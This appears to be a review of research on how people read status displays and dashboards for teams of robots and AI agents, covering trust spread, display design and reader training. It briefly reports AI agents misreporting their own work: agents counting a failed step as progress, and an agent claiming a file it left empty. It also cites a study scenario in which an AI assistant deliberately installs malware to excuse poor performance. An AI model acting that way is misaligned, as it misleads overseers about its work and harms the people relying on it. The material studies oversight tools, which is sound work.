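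According to Lopez and colleagues, feedback on each drone stopped participants from trusting all four equally, but the inaccurate drone still lowered trust in the accurate ones.

Kluck and colleagues (2018) tried to make the drones easier to tell apart by sight. According to Lopez and colleagues, half of the participants worked with four drones that looked alike and half with four that differed in color, wing shape and size. In both groups, trust in one drone affected trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues suspect that people noticed the differences but still saw each aircraft as "just another UAV" (uncrewed aerial vehicle).

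Experience may do more than appearance to keep a fault in one component from lowering trust in the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which experienced fighter pilots watched four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. An unreliable drone did not significantly lower their trust in the reliable ones. This fits the plant experiments, where people also had more time to learn how separate components behave. But a drop too small to be statistically significant can still be real, and fighter pilots differ from students in many ways besides experience with aircraft.

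### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

In the drone experiment, participants could learn from feedback that the other drones were accurate. Surveys have asked what people think when they know only that one device has failed.

Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that their automation had failed. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, wing flaps, landing gear and seat-back screens from −3 to +3. In a second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light, and rated the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. In both surveys, participants had less trust in the failed device and in others unrelated to it.

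The reported effects were large, with a partial eta squared of 0.37 for the aircraft and 0.33 for the car. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis. But these figures average over all five devices, including the one that failed, so they overstate how much the loss of trust spread to the others.

In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice used the oxygen-mask story with 392 people, half from India and half from the United States. One analysis left out the ratings of the masks, giving a cleaner measure of the effect on trust in everything else, and the effect was still 0.18. Participants also had less trust in people who had no part in the fault, including the pilot, the flight attendants and the airline's chief executive.

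Among the Indian participants, emotion may explain about half of the link between the failure and lower trust in the other devices. The correlation was −0.35, and it fell to −0.18 after Mehta and Rice controlled for how participants felt about the situation. But participants reported their feelings and their trust in the same questionnaire, so low trust could also have caused the bad feelings.

Rice and colleagues examined which traits predict how much a person's distrust spreads from a faulty component to the others. Only a tendency to feel negative when automated devices fail did so, explaining 21 percent of the variation in the aircraft survey and 18 percent in the car survey. Self-rated knowledge of automation did not predict the spread. That fits the idea that knowing a particular system matters more than general technical knowledge, but these analyses included only 49 and 61 people,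 so they could easily have missed weaker predictors.

### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried separating components in a different way, by giving each one its own voice. Eighty-two students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms. In each trial they could move a slider themselves or let a voice assistant do it. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each with its own name, voice and room.

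All four rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living room's automation was right only 60 percent of the time, while the other three rooms stayed perfect. After each trial, the assistant reported whether it had set the lights correctly. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 at the end of each stage. In this table, the figures for the other rooms are averages of the three:

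| | One voice: before the fault | One voice: after | Four voices: before the fault | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Trials automated, living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Trials automated, other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust changed for every room, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as system-wide trust. But trust in the three reliable rooms rose, whereas in the gauge and drone experiments a fault had lowered trust.

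A failure to tell the rooms apart does not easily explain a rise in trust. After the fault, students with one voice rated the good rooms 44 points above the bad one, compared with only 18 points for students with four voices. The students with one voice were also closer to the truth, since the good rooms never failed. Lopez and colleagues consider whether these students were simply correcting ratings that had been too low, but prefer the system-wide explanation because trust in the good rooms changed when the rooms' reliability had not.

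However, the good rooms had a longer record by then, which is a sound reason to trust them more but doesn't explain why only one group did so. Perhaps an assistant that openly reports its failures in the living room is more believable when it reports success in the kitchen. With four assistants, honest reports from the living room assistant would not be evidence about the others. The contrast with a bad room may also have made the good ones look better. Lopez and colleagues cite a study by Ross (2008) in which a reliable component seemed more trustworthy alongside an unreliable one.

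So distinct voices kept trust in the good rooms unchanged when it would otherwise have improved. The experiment does not show that voices would stop one bad drone from lowering trust in three good ones. It also can't isolate the effect of the voices, because the four assistants had separate names and screen entries too.

Across both groups, students automated the living room less after the fault and the other rooms more. The number of voices did not significantly affect this shift (p = 0.295), so behavior did not clearly follow the same pattern as trust. Lopez and colleagues conclude that the voices affected how people felt about the system but perhaps had less effect on what they did.

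The averages suggest the gap may be smaller than it seems. In the one-voice group, trust in the good rooms rose by 19 points and their use rose by 17 percentage points, while both fell slightly in the four-voice group. Students varied so much in how often they used the automation that 82 may have been too few to show a real difference between one voice and four.

### Swarms and AI systems

People rarely deal with the robots in a swarm one at a time, so researchers ask whether a few failing robots lower trust in the whole group. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, ran an online study in which each participant saw swarms with different levels of degradation. Participants were less willing to rely on a swarm the more degraded its robots were, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets it had reached. They also thought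 degraded swarms were worse at staying together, avoiding obstacles and exploring efficiently.

Some of that caution may be justified. A failing robot can lead the neighbors that steer by it off course, and a swarm that reached its targets may still have less spare capacity for later tasks.

Trust may also carry over between tasks within a single general-purpose AI system, which can be good at one task and bad at another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel plans and 90 percent on questions about pictures. Participants did the tasks in varying orders. Those whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

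Much of this apparent spread of trust from task to task may come from some people being more optimistic about AI throughout. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the 3 to 4 points shrank to 0.4 and were no longer significant, though that test is weak because it has only two observations per person. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task had a small effect. Having just done the 90 percent task instead of the 30 percent task raised people's expectations for the next one by about 5 points out of 100.

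Larger effects have appeared when people judge separate AI systems. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments in which over 3,000 people read about wrong decisions in government welfare programs. People generalized from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one person's failure to other people. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) had people do several tasks with help from different algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

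One AI's bad behavior may lower people's opinion of other AIs, even when that AI has its own name. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) told 684 people about a named assistant, either an AI or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. People who read about the AI judged AIs in general more harshly, but reading about the human did not make people harsher toward humans in general. These were judgments of moral character, and people may react differently to a fault in a lighting system.

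A fault in one component does not always lower trust in the others, especially when the components are very different. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) examined how people judge a human expert who works with an AI, in academic advising and in medicine. The expert's errors lowered trust in the expert on all three measures, but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the two as a team. The researchers did not test whether the effect was significantly larger for the expert than for the AI. Still, the result fits Lopez and colleagues' suggestion that people judge components separately only when they see them as fundamentally different.

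AI agents can show a similar pattern when they check one another's work. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), some models re-checked only the teammate that had failed, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models re-checked others as well, so a single unreliable agent could increase checking across the whole team. The differences between models are tentative because each condition had only five or ten runs. If a status display showed these extra checks, a person reading it might doubt agents that had made no mistakes.

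### From trust to beliefs about finished tasks

None of these experiments reproduces P4's error. Their participants mostly rated how much they would trust a component after another had failed, whereas P4 judged finished work after a success. These judgments can differ. For example, a farmer may believe that a drone has finished taking today's photographs but still not trust it to fly tomorrow.

We also can't simply reverse the results and predict that a success in one component will raise trust in the others. In the lighting experiment, a fault in one room raised trust in the other rooms, so trust in the other components need not move in the same direction as trust in the first. The trust research does make it more plausible that a person may fail to judge each component separately, even when they have information about each one, as P4 did.

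The link to the other recorded error is more direct. P7 and P9 mistook the base station's empty squares for a failure. If people respond to an imagined fault as they do to a real one, readers who make this mistake may also lose trust in the nine robots that worked. The mistake is much like a false alarm, the kind of error that spread distrust most in the gauge experiments. This is a prediction, because Bae and colleagues did not measure trust.

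### When one fault should count against the rest

When one component fails, it is reasonable for a person to trust the others less if the same cause may affect them. How much less depends on what else the person knows about them.

Suppose the farmer's two drones came from the same batch, and there is a 10 percent chance that the whole batch has defective cameras. A defective camera fails on 30 percent of flights and a sound one on 2 percent. Then the north drone's camera fails on its first flight. By Bayes' rule:

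P(defective batch | failure) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.625

The chance that the south drone's camera will fail on its next flight is therefore 0.625 × 0.3 + 0.375 × 0.02, or 19.5 percent. It would have been 4.8 percent without the news about the north drone. But the south drone's own record can outweigh that news:

| South drone's flights so far, all without a fault | Chance of a fault on its next flight, before the news | After the north drone's failure |
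|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.1% |

The airline passengers knew nothing about the landing gear except that the same airline had let its oxygen masks go wrong. Poor maintenance could affect both, so it was sensible to lose some trust in the landing gear, though we can't tell from the survey whether people lost too much. In the drone experiment, participants received performance information and the other drones made no errors, so participants had less reason to doubt those drones as the record grew.

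Two software agents may use the same language model as well as the same sources. An error by one is then a good reason to check the other if they do similar work, but a weaker reason if their tasks differ.

A person may also have good reason to stop using every component even if they still trust some of them. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if all its subsystems work. If the heater in a pasteurization plant fails, the operator should stop the pumps too, however reliable they are, because they would be moving unsafe milk.

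## Display designs that separate the states

The smallest change proposed for MOSAIC Viewer is a glyph that distinguishes the base station from the other agents. After hearing P7 and P9 explain their answers, Bae and colleagues concluded that adding one could have avoided the confusion. They did not test the glyph in the study because the idea came out of it.

The symbol would have to mean "this agent does not navigate". P7 and P9 would have learned nothing new from a symbol that meant "this is the base station", since both said aloud that the unfilled squares belonged to the base station.

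### Marking tasks that do not apply

A symbol for the base station would also leave most of the exempt tasks unmarked. In the run where only four robots could do science, the base station had three of the 18 science triangles that did not apply. The other 15 belonged to five robots outside the science zones, which are exempt only until they drive into one.

A more general remedy gives each state its own mark. This table shows the run as MOSAIC Viewer draws it, and as it might look with a dash for a task that does not apply and an exclamation mark for a blocked one:

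| Agent | Navigation now | Navigation redrawn | Science now | Science redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 | ■ ■ ■ | ■ ■ ■ | ▲ ▲ ▲ | ▲ ▲ ▲ |
| Agent 5 | ■ ■ ■ | ■ ■ ■ | ▲ ▲ △ | ▲ ▲ ! |
| Agents 1 and 6 | ■ ■ ■ | ■ ■ ■ | △ △ △ | △ △ △ |
| Agents 0, 2, 4, 7 and 8 | ■ ■ ■ | ■ ■ ■ | △ △ △ | – – – |
| Base station | □ □ □ | – – – | △ △ △ | – – – |

In the redrawn columns, an empty shape always means that the task applies to the agent but never started. Readers would still need to know that science is optional to judge whether Agents 1 and 6 had done anything wrong, and putting the word "optional" in the column heading would be enough to tell them.

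The dashes would be easy to produce, because the scheduler needs data on which tasks apply to which agents before it can plan. The exclamation mark is harder, because the software would have to diagnose why a task never ran. Bae and colleagues describe an operator doing this for Agent 5's last task by comparing the timeline with a map of the radio links. If the software made the wrong diagnosis, the reader could end up looking for the wrong fault.

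New symbols can also confuse people. For *Who Did What?*, Rapp, Feick and colleagues (2026) designed ten cartoon figures, each with a prop to show an AI agent's specialty, and revised them over several rounds of feedback. In ratings from 91 people, only six figures scored clearly higher for their intended specialty than for any other. The figure meant to suggest summarizing held several documents in one hand and a shorter one in the other, but people rated it slightly higher for improving a text. For an exempt task, the word "exempt" may be safer than a new symbol.

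Counting only eligible agents can also keep exemptions from looking like failures. MOSAIC Viewer does this only for science. Bae and colleagues reasoned that navigation is compulsory, so operators could judge the scheduler by how much optional work it fitted in. A line such as "Navigation: 9 of 9 required agents, 1 exempt" would have directly contradicted P7 and P9. Without "1 exempt", a reader who sees "9 of 9" above ten rows may wonder what happened to the tenth.

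Such a count is only as accurate as the information about which robots are eligible. Each robot determines for itself whether it is in a science zone. If the display relies on those reports and Agent 6 wrongly places itself outside the zone, the count for the first science task would go from two out of four to two out of three. Progress would seem to improve although no robot had done any more work.

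A display can also leave out the empty cells that people misread. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for developers who run several AI coding agents at once. It shows one card per task, in columns for finished, running and upcoming work, so it has no empty space for an agent never meant to do the task. But a list cannot show that a task is missing by mistake. If a scheduling fault left a rover with no navigation tasks, MOSAIC's grid would show three empty squares, while a list would show nothing.

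### Showing how far the work has got

For partly finished work, a display can replace the empty or filled mark with an amount. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Project Progress Desk*, describe a desktop program that gives each of a developer's AI coding projects a progress bar. An AI agent drafts a checklist for the project and gives every item a weight. The length of the bar is:

Progress = Σᵢ wᵢ × fᵢ

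Here wᵢ is item i's share of the project and fᵢ is the fraction of that item completed. The agents doing the work report against the checklist but do not write it. Their reports are short "receipts" that state the result, the supporting files, any obstacle and the next step.

In the demonstration, which uses simulated data, a set of 30 baseline runs makes up 30 percent of a project. An agent reports that it has now finished 23 of them, up from 17:

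| Source of the points | Before the receipt | After the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline runs | 30 × 17/30 = 17 | 30 × 23/30 = 23 |
| Other work backed by receipts | 30 | 30 |
| An agent's earlier estimate for work without receipts | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Total | 58.4 | 64.4 |

The program draws the points backed by receipts in a dark shade and the estimated points in a lighter one, with the date of the estimate. Readers can see how much of the bar is estimated, which an ordinary progress bar does not show.

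One of the team's real projects shows why the weights matter. All 30 component checks had passed, but the project stood at 25 percent because integration and configuration were unfinished and a storage problem was blocking the quality tests. A display that reported only "30 of 30 checks passed" would have been accurate, but many readers would have thought the project was nearly done, a mistake much like P4's.

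The percentage depends on weights that the reader may disagree with. If the baseline runs had a weight of 10 percent, the same six runs would add two points instead of six. The percentage also doesn't show how much time is left, since the last item may take the longest. A bar that has stopped moving looks the same whether the agent is stuck or just slow. For that reason, the program also uses colors for blocked projects and pending decisions, and it shows the date of the latest evidence when the user points at a project.

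The receipts catch only some false reports. The program accepts a receipt only if its files are inside the project and match their hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from the files' contents. A match shows that a file hasn't changed since the agent reported it, but not that the file is any good, so users have to open the files to judge them. An agent that claimed to have created a file but left it empty, like the one in Mittal and colleagues' survey, could pass the check because an empty file also has a hash.

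About 30 people in the lab have been using the program since September 2026. One workspace held 36 projects, ten of them blocked or waiting for a decision. This experience is the only evidence for the design so far. Ye and colleagues plan a controlled comparison with an ordinary project table to see how well people find blocked projects and choose what to work on next.

### Showing which results are connected

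P4 misread the team even though MOSAIC Viewer had a feature for tracing dependencies. Users can highlight all the tasks in an agent's chain on the timeline, including any that another robot carried out. P4 highlighted Agent 3's chain and still answered "yes" for everyone.

The highlighting showed P4 the links within one chain, but not that Agent 3's chain had no link to Agent 5's, because a display that draws only connections has no way to mark independence. A reader who believes that the robots work in tandem would see nothing in the highlighted chain to contradict that. A short label, such as "each robot's science counts separately", would address that belief directly.

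Whether the rows are arranged by task or by agent may matter too. Bae and colleagues observed that roboticists at work first looked at the team task by task to see what was finished, and looked agent by agent only when something had failed. P4's question was about whether a task was finished, but P4 answered it by following a single agent. A row that said "Last science step: Agent 3 done; Agents 1, 5 and 6 not done" would have shown the mixed result in one place. The study did not compare the two arrangements, so this is a guess.

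*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes hiding most dependencies until they cause trouble. The program breaks a request, such as planning a trip to San Francisco, into goals for the flight, hotel and itinerary. It shows the user progress toward each goal but not which agent is doing what. If two results clash, such as an outbound flight that overlaps with an evening show, the program opens a panel that displays the goals above the agents' tasks, highlights the clash and suggests repairs. Only the affected branches pause, so the user can also see which work the clash does not affect.

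This approach keeps the screen simple, but it may miss dependencies that produce no conflict. In Schömbs and colleagues' example of the online seller, the negotiating and sales agents act on the pricing agent's mistake, so no conflict arises among the three. The panel might stay closed unless the seller had set a minimum price for the program to check.

OrchVis also gives each goal a satisfaction score:

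S = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

Hard conditions are requirements, soft ones are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. Suppose a trip has four requirements and two preferences, and λ is 0.5. A plan that breaks the budget but meets everything else scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. A plan that meets all four requirements but neither preference scores 1.00. The unacceptable plan scores higher, which could not happen in this example if λ were below 0.25. OrchVis also reports whether each goal has been achieved, and a reader who wants to know whether anything has failed should look at that first. Zhou has not yet run user studies, so nobody knows how people would read the score and the goal reports together.

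Before people can judge whether two agents depend on each other, they have to notice that there are two agents. Rapp and colleagues, most of whom work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, built an office assistant out of five agents and tested four ways of showing who had contributed to an answer:

- a short text naming the agents
- a longer text that also gave each agent's purpose
- one cartoon figure combining the agents' symbols
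- a separate figure next to each agent's contribution

The researchers recruited 124 people online and analyzed data from 121, each of whom did four tasks with one version. The versions did not differ significantly in how satisfied people were with the explanations, how much their trust changed or how demanding they found the work. With about 30 people per version, the experiment could have missed modest differences, though a Bayesian analysis somewhat favored no difference. The questionnaires also measured how people felt about the explanations, not whether they could say which agent had done what.

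Interviews with 20 of the participants, five per version, suggest that the versions did affect people's mental models. Most people who saw the short text thought they were dealing with one agent, and the combined figure left a similar impression. The separate figures distinguished the agents most clearly, although one person who saw them still described a single system with "different personalities".

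Clearer separation could create a new error, in which users assume that the agents' results are independent. One participant trusted the answers more because there were several figures, reasoning that "if all the angles check out" the answer is probably true. But the agents all ran on the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so they could easily make the same mistake. Separate figures, like the distinct voices in the smart-home experiment, show that there are several agents but not whether their results are independent.

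### Keeping the overview and the detail apart

A display that marks every state and every link may overwhelm its readers. DiLLS, a tool Sheng and colleagues built for developers of AI agent teams, deals with this by showing the work in three layers. The top layer lists the agents' plans and marks each action as completed, failed or not started. Clicking an action opens a summary of the steps taken, and clicking a step opens the original log.

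Twelve developers used DiLLS to diagnose one failed run and plain logs to diagnose another, with 20 minutes for each. With DiLLS, they found more failures (an average of 3.67, compared with 2.25), were more confident in their findings (4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.42) and reported a lower workload. Nine said that the marks for completed, failed and unstarted actions helped them decide where to look. This study is the closest thing to a controlled test of distinct marks for any of these tools, but DiLLS also added summaries, filters and links between layers, so the experiment cannot show how much the marks contributed.

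Finding more failures is an improvement only if they are real. Sheng and colleagues had no list of correct answers, so they asked participants to back each failure with evidence and checked how much participants agreed. Three people reviewed each failed run in each condition. All three agreed on 58 percent of the failures found with DiLLS and 20 percent of those found with the logs. This suggests that DiLLS drew people's attention to the same problems, though its summaries could also have misled them in the same way.

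The summaries can be wrong because they rely partly on what the agents report about their own progress. In one run, the agents found the same web address as they had under their previous plan and again failed to extract the information they needed, but they counted this as progress. A participant caught the mistake by looking at the details, but someone who read only the top layer would have seen the step marked as progress.

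ParallelPilot is for work that is still running. Before the agents start, it draws a graph that distinguishes independent tasks, tasks that would edit the same file, and tasks that need another task's output. While they work, it updates each task's card about every 2.5 seconds. A running card is blue. If an agent has a question, its card turns yellow and blinks, and the question appears beside it. When an agent reports finishing, the card turns green and prompts the developer to inspect and confirm the result. Unlike a single tick, this display distinguishes work that an agent says is done from work that a person has checked.

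Sixteen developers worked on one set of six coding tasks with ParallelPilot and another without it, with 20 minutes for each set:

| Average per developer, unless stated | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
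| Self-rated understanding of dependencies (1 to 7) | 3.44 | 5.50 |

The number of tasks finished per minute rose by 63 percent, and people reported spending less effort tracking the agents. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or rate their attempts to redirect the agents as significantly more successful. Long and colleagues conclude that an overview helps people keep up with agents, but that steering them requires quick access to the code and other evidence behind the overview.

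Part of the gain may have come from instruction, because participants watched a five-minute video that taught a method for supervising several agents before they used ParallelPilot. Those who worked without the tool first had not yet seen the video. The dependency rating was also self-reported, so a developer who had confidently misunderstood the graph would have given a high score.

These two experiments tested layered and centralized displays almost entirely on developers, so the results may not carry over to an office worker with four agents and no knowledge of code. They also may not hold for people new to the displays, because both teams explained their tools before the test, and Sheng and colleagues also explained how the agents were organized.

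### Supervising hundreds of vehicles

Researchers who study people supervising many robots use "transparency" to mean how well a system lets its operator understand what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. One comparison favored a display that did not draw every robot, although drawing them all might seem the most transparent option.

In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) analyzed data from 56 people who each supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group searched for the best of several sites and moved there once enough of its drones agreed. Half the participants saw every drone as a colored dot. The rest saw each group as a rectangle with four sections, one for each state a drone could be in: uncommitted, favoring a site, committed to it or moving there. A section was brighter when more drones were in its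 state. Every minute, the researchers asked participants a question about the groups' current state, what it meant or what would happen next.

| With groups that could decide for themselves | Every drone shown | Summary of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers: perceiving the current state | 59% | 92% |
| Correct answers: understanding what it meant | 72% | 88% |
| Correct answers: predicting what came next | 65% | 90% |
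| Successful choices of site | 75% | 88% |
| Average time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Mental demand (points toward a workload score of 100) | 19.3 | 23.6 |

People who saw the summaries understood more and chose better, but found the task more mentally demanding. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that changes in a group were harder to see in the summaries, so people had to open more information windows to work out what was happening. They left many of these windows open, and objects covered about 31 percent of the screen, compared with 30 percent in the version with 800 dots.

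The extra mental demand did not appear with a simpler control program that required the operator to guide each decision. People with the summaries still answered more questions correctly (87 percent, against 68), and this time their overall workload was lower. The mental demand of a display can therefore depend on how much the agents decide for themselves, and Roundtree and colleagues found that no combination of display and control program was best on every measure.

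The researchers combined two separate experiments, with participants from different universities, instead of assigning people to displays at random. Those who saw the summaries also practiced with an additional control program, in some cases before the trial reported in the table. These differences may explain part of the gap in correct answers, but at 25 percentage points the gap is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

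Other experiments have varied how much an AI assistant reveals to someone commanding a smaller, mixed team of vehicles. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, used this design to study operators' performance, trust and workload together, since improving one might worsen another. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports user tests of two interfaces, one for managing a team of robotic vehicles. With more transparency, people and agents performed better together, and people's trust matched the agent's abilities more closely.

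*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies in which trust rose as the agents became more transparent, but stopped rising when the interface also showed how uncertain they were. This may be a good result, because an agent's uncertainty is a reason not to trust it more. In these studies, greater transparency did not necessarily increase workload.

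### How much of the scheduler to show

Beyond adding a symbol, Bae and colleagues argue that a display meant to work for any scheduler and readers of any background would have to show many of the scheduler's mechanisms, as well as each agent's state. Ten of their 12 participants also asked for more about the reasoning behind the schedule, and one wanted to check whether the computer's solution was the best.

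The main objection to these displays is clutter. Early versions of MOSAIC Viewer layered several kinds of information on top of one another, and users struggled to make sense of the result. Bae and colleagues also doubt that the final design would stay legible with hundreds of agents. The number of possible dependencies grows faster than the number of agents, reaching 9,900 among 100 agents. Even a little explanation can confuse readers. In Rapp and colleagues' experiment, some of the people who saw the longer text ignored it, and several were unsure whether it was part of the answer.

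Showing how the scheduler works would also be an indirect way to correct the two recorded errors. P7 and P9 lacked one fact about the task rules, and P4 lacked another. A full account of how the scheduler weighs rewards, battery levels and radio links could include both facts, but a newcomer would still have to find them.

Layers that open on request are a reasonable compromise for people who have a question. The participant who asked why Agent 5's work went to Agent 4 would have known what to click on. P7 and P9 already had an explanation for the empty squares, so they would have had little reason to open a panel that corrected it. Any rule that changes the meaning of a mark therefore needs to be visible next to the mark, while the reasons for a particular schedule can go in a layer below.

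Bae and colleagues also suggest a "what-if" mode, which would let roboticists change the scheduler's settings and see how the plan changes. A similar feature could help readers test their beliefs about dependencies. P4 could have marked Agent 3's chain as failed and checked whether Agent 5's result changed, but P4 would first have had to start doubting that the robots succeed or fail together.

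## Training readers and testing what they understood

P7 and P9 misread the base station's squares even though Bae and colleagues had set no time limit on their training. Participants stopped when they felt comfortable with the display, but someone who has learned a wrong rule can also feel comfortable until the rule fails.

The training also seems to have covered the symbols rather than the task rules that the questions required. A reader could learn that squares stand for navigation and that a filled shape means a finished task without learning that the base station does not navigate or that each robot's science counts separately. Bae and colleagues write that they trained people "on the interface", and the recorded errors are what we would expect from readers who know the symbols but not the rules.

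Practice with feedback might have exposed the gap. The NASA participants worked through three scenarios and wrote down their answers, but apparently nobody told them whether those answers were correct.

### Learning what connects to what

Explaining how a system works can help people use it. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) showed this with a small control panel. Forty people learned ten procedures for making a light flash, including eight for malfunctions. Half learned the steps by rote. The others first studied a diagram and a description that presented the panel as the weapons control of the starship Enterprise from *Star Trek*. In this description, power flowed from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, and a selector connected one of them to the weapon. They had to pass a quiz on the explanation before learning the procedures.

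| | Learned by rote | Learned with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct responses, all three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Used a shortcut where one existed, after a week | 16% | 48% |

The explanation took 19 minutes to learn and saved only about 13 minutes of training on the procedures, so the benefit came later, in better recall and more efficient operation.

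Most people in both groups responded wrongly to one malfunction. When the weapon itself was broken, an indicator light showed that the main accumulator was working, so switching to the other accumulator could not help. Yet 80 percent of those with the explanation and 90 percent of those without it switched. Kieras and Bovair think people had merged several procedures into one, in which they tried the accumulator they were told to use and then always tried the other. Norman's calculator users did something similar when they pressed CLEAR on every machine. The meaning of the indicator lights was also among the hardest parts of the quiz. People who know how a system works may still need practice in interpreting particular indicator lights.

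In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. In the first round, those without the explanation tried an average of 23.1 actions per malfunction, and those with it tried 9.2. By the third round, those without it needed only 8.2, about as many as the others had needed in the second round. Trial and error worked because people could see the light flash as soon as they succeeded. Dashboard readers often get no such signal, and a wrong reading can go uncorrected until someone acts on it.

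Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then tested which part of the explanation helped. Some of the 30 participants learned which controls and components were connected. Others read an account of the weapon's invented *Star Trek* physics, including dilithium crystals and boson generators. This account was about as long as the other lessons but left out the controls and the actual power paths. People who knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions per procedure, whether or not they had also read the physics, compared with 21.0 for people who did not know them. The physics alone made no significant difference, but each group that lacked the connections had only five people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

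For a status display, the equivalent of knowing the connections is knowing which tasks apply to which agents, and whose result depends on whose. Explaining how MOSAIC searches for the best schedule is more like explaining the boson generators. It may interest roboticists who want to improve the scheduler, but it would probably not have helped P7 and P9 much.

### Fifteen extra minutes on a music recommender

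Software agents often work in less visible ways than the control panel, which had a fixed wiring diagram. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested whether ordinary users could learn how one such agent reasons. They built an internet radio program that chose songs and let users correct its choices. All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on using it. About half then had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it measured the similarity of artists and where it got the words that described them.

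Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions about how to steer the program toward a stated goal, once after the tutorial and again after five days of using the program at home. The score also took account of how sure people were:

Score = Σᵢ correctnessᵢ × confidenceᵢ

Each answer scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4 that depends on how many of the choices the person felt able to rule out. Total scores range from −24, for someone who is sure and wrong every time, to 24, for someone who is sure and right every time. On three questions like the one that P7 and P9 got wrong, a reader fully confident in the wrong rule would score −12, while a reader who guessed wrong with the lowest confidence would score −3. Both would score zero on an ordinary quiz, although the first reader is more likely to act on the mistake.

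People who had the longer tutorial scored significantly higher on both days, and the result was nearly the same when Kulesza and colleagues ignored confidence. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so the benefit of the longer tutorial lasted, and using the program did not make up for the shorter one. With the control panel, by contrast, people without the explanation caught up after a few rounds, probably because a light either flashes or doesn't, while a disappointing song can have many causes.

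The longer tutorial did not make people significantly more satisfied with the program's playlists. Because one group had more teaching, the study also does not show that a lesson about reasoning is always better than a lesson about use. For a dashboard, the more useful finding is that 15 minutes of teaching was enough for people with almost no background in computer science, and that they reported no greater workload than the others.

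### Practicing on cases that go wrong

Warning learners that a system sometimes fails may do little until they have seen it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's air supply with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid caught all ten faults for half of the students but missed two for the other half, whose records the experimenter then reviewed with them.

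In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced such failures in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22 and 18 percent, so the first group seem to have learned more from one real failure than from the warning. The analysis covered only 23 students, but the first difference is statistically significant.

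The benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, in almost equal shares from both groups. Most of them had not checked all the relevant readings, but a fifth had looked at everything they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. That error is closer to P7 and P9's problem than carelessness is. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) found the reverse. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

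The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent people from relying wrongly on imperfect aids. The spacecraft experiment partly fits that conclusion, because the warning had little effect and some students still missed faults after practice. But the experiment also suggests that practice can make an error less common if it includes that error.

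People learning to read status displays therefore need examples that address both recorded errors. Seeing a run in which one robot finished and the others did not could have helped P4. P7 and P9 already saw a failure where there was none, so more examples of failure might have made their readings less accurate. They needed to see a run in which a row was empty but nothing was wrong.

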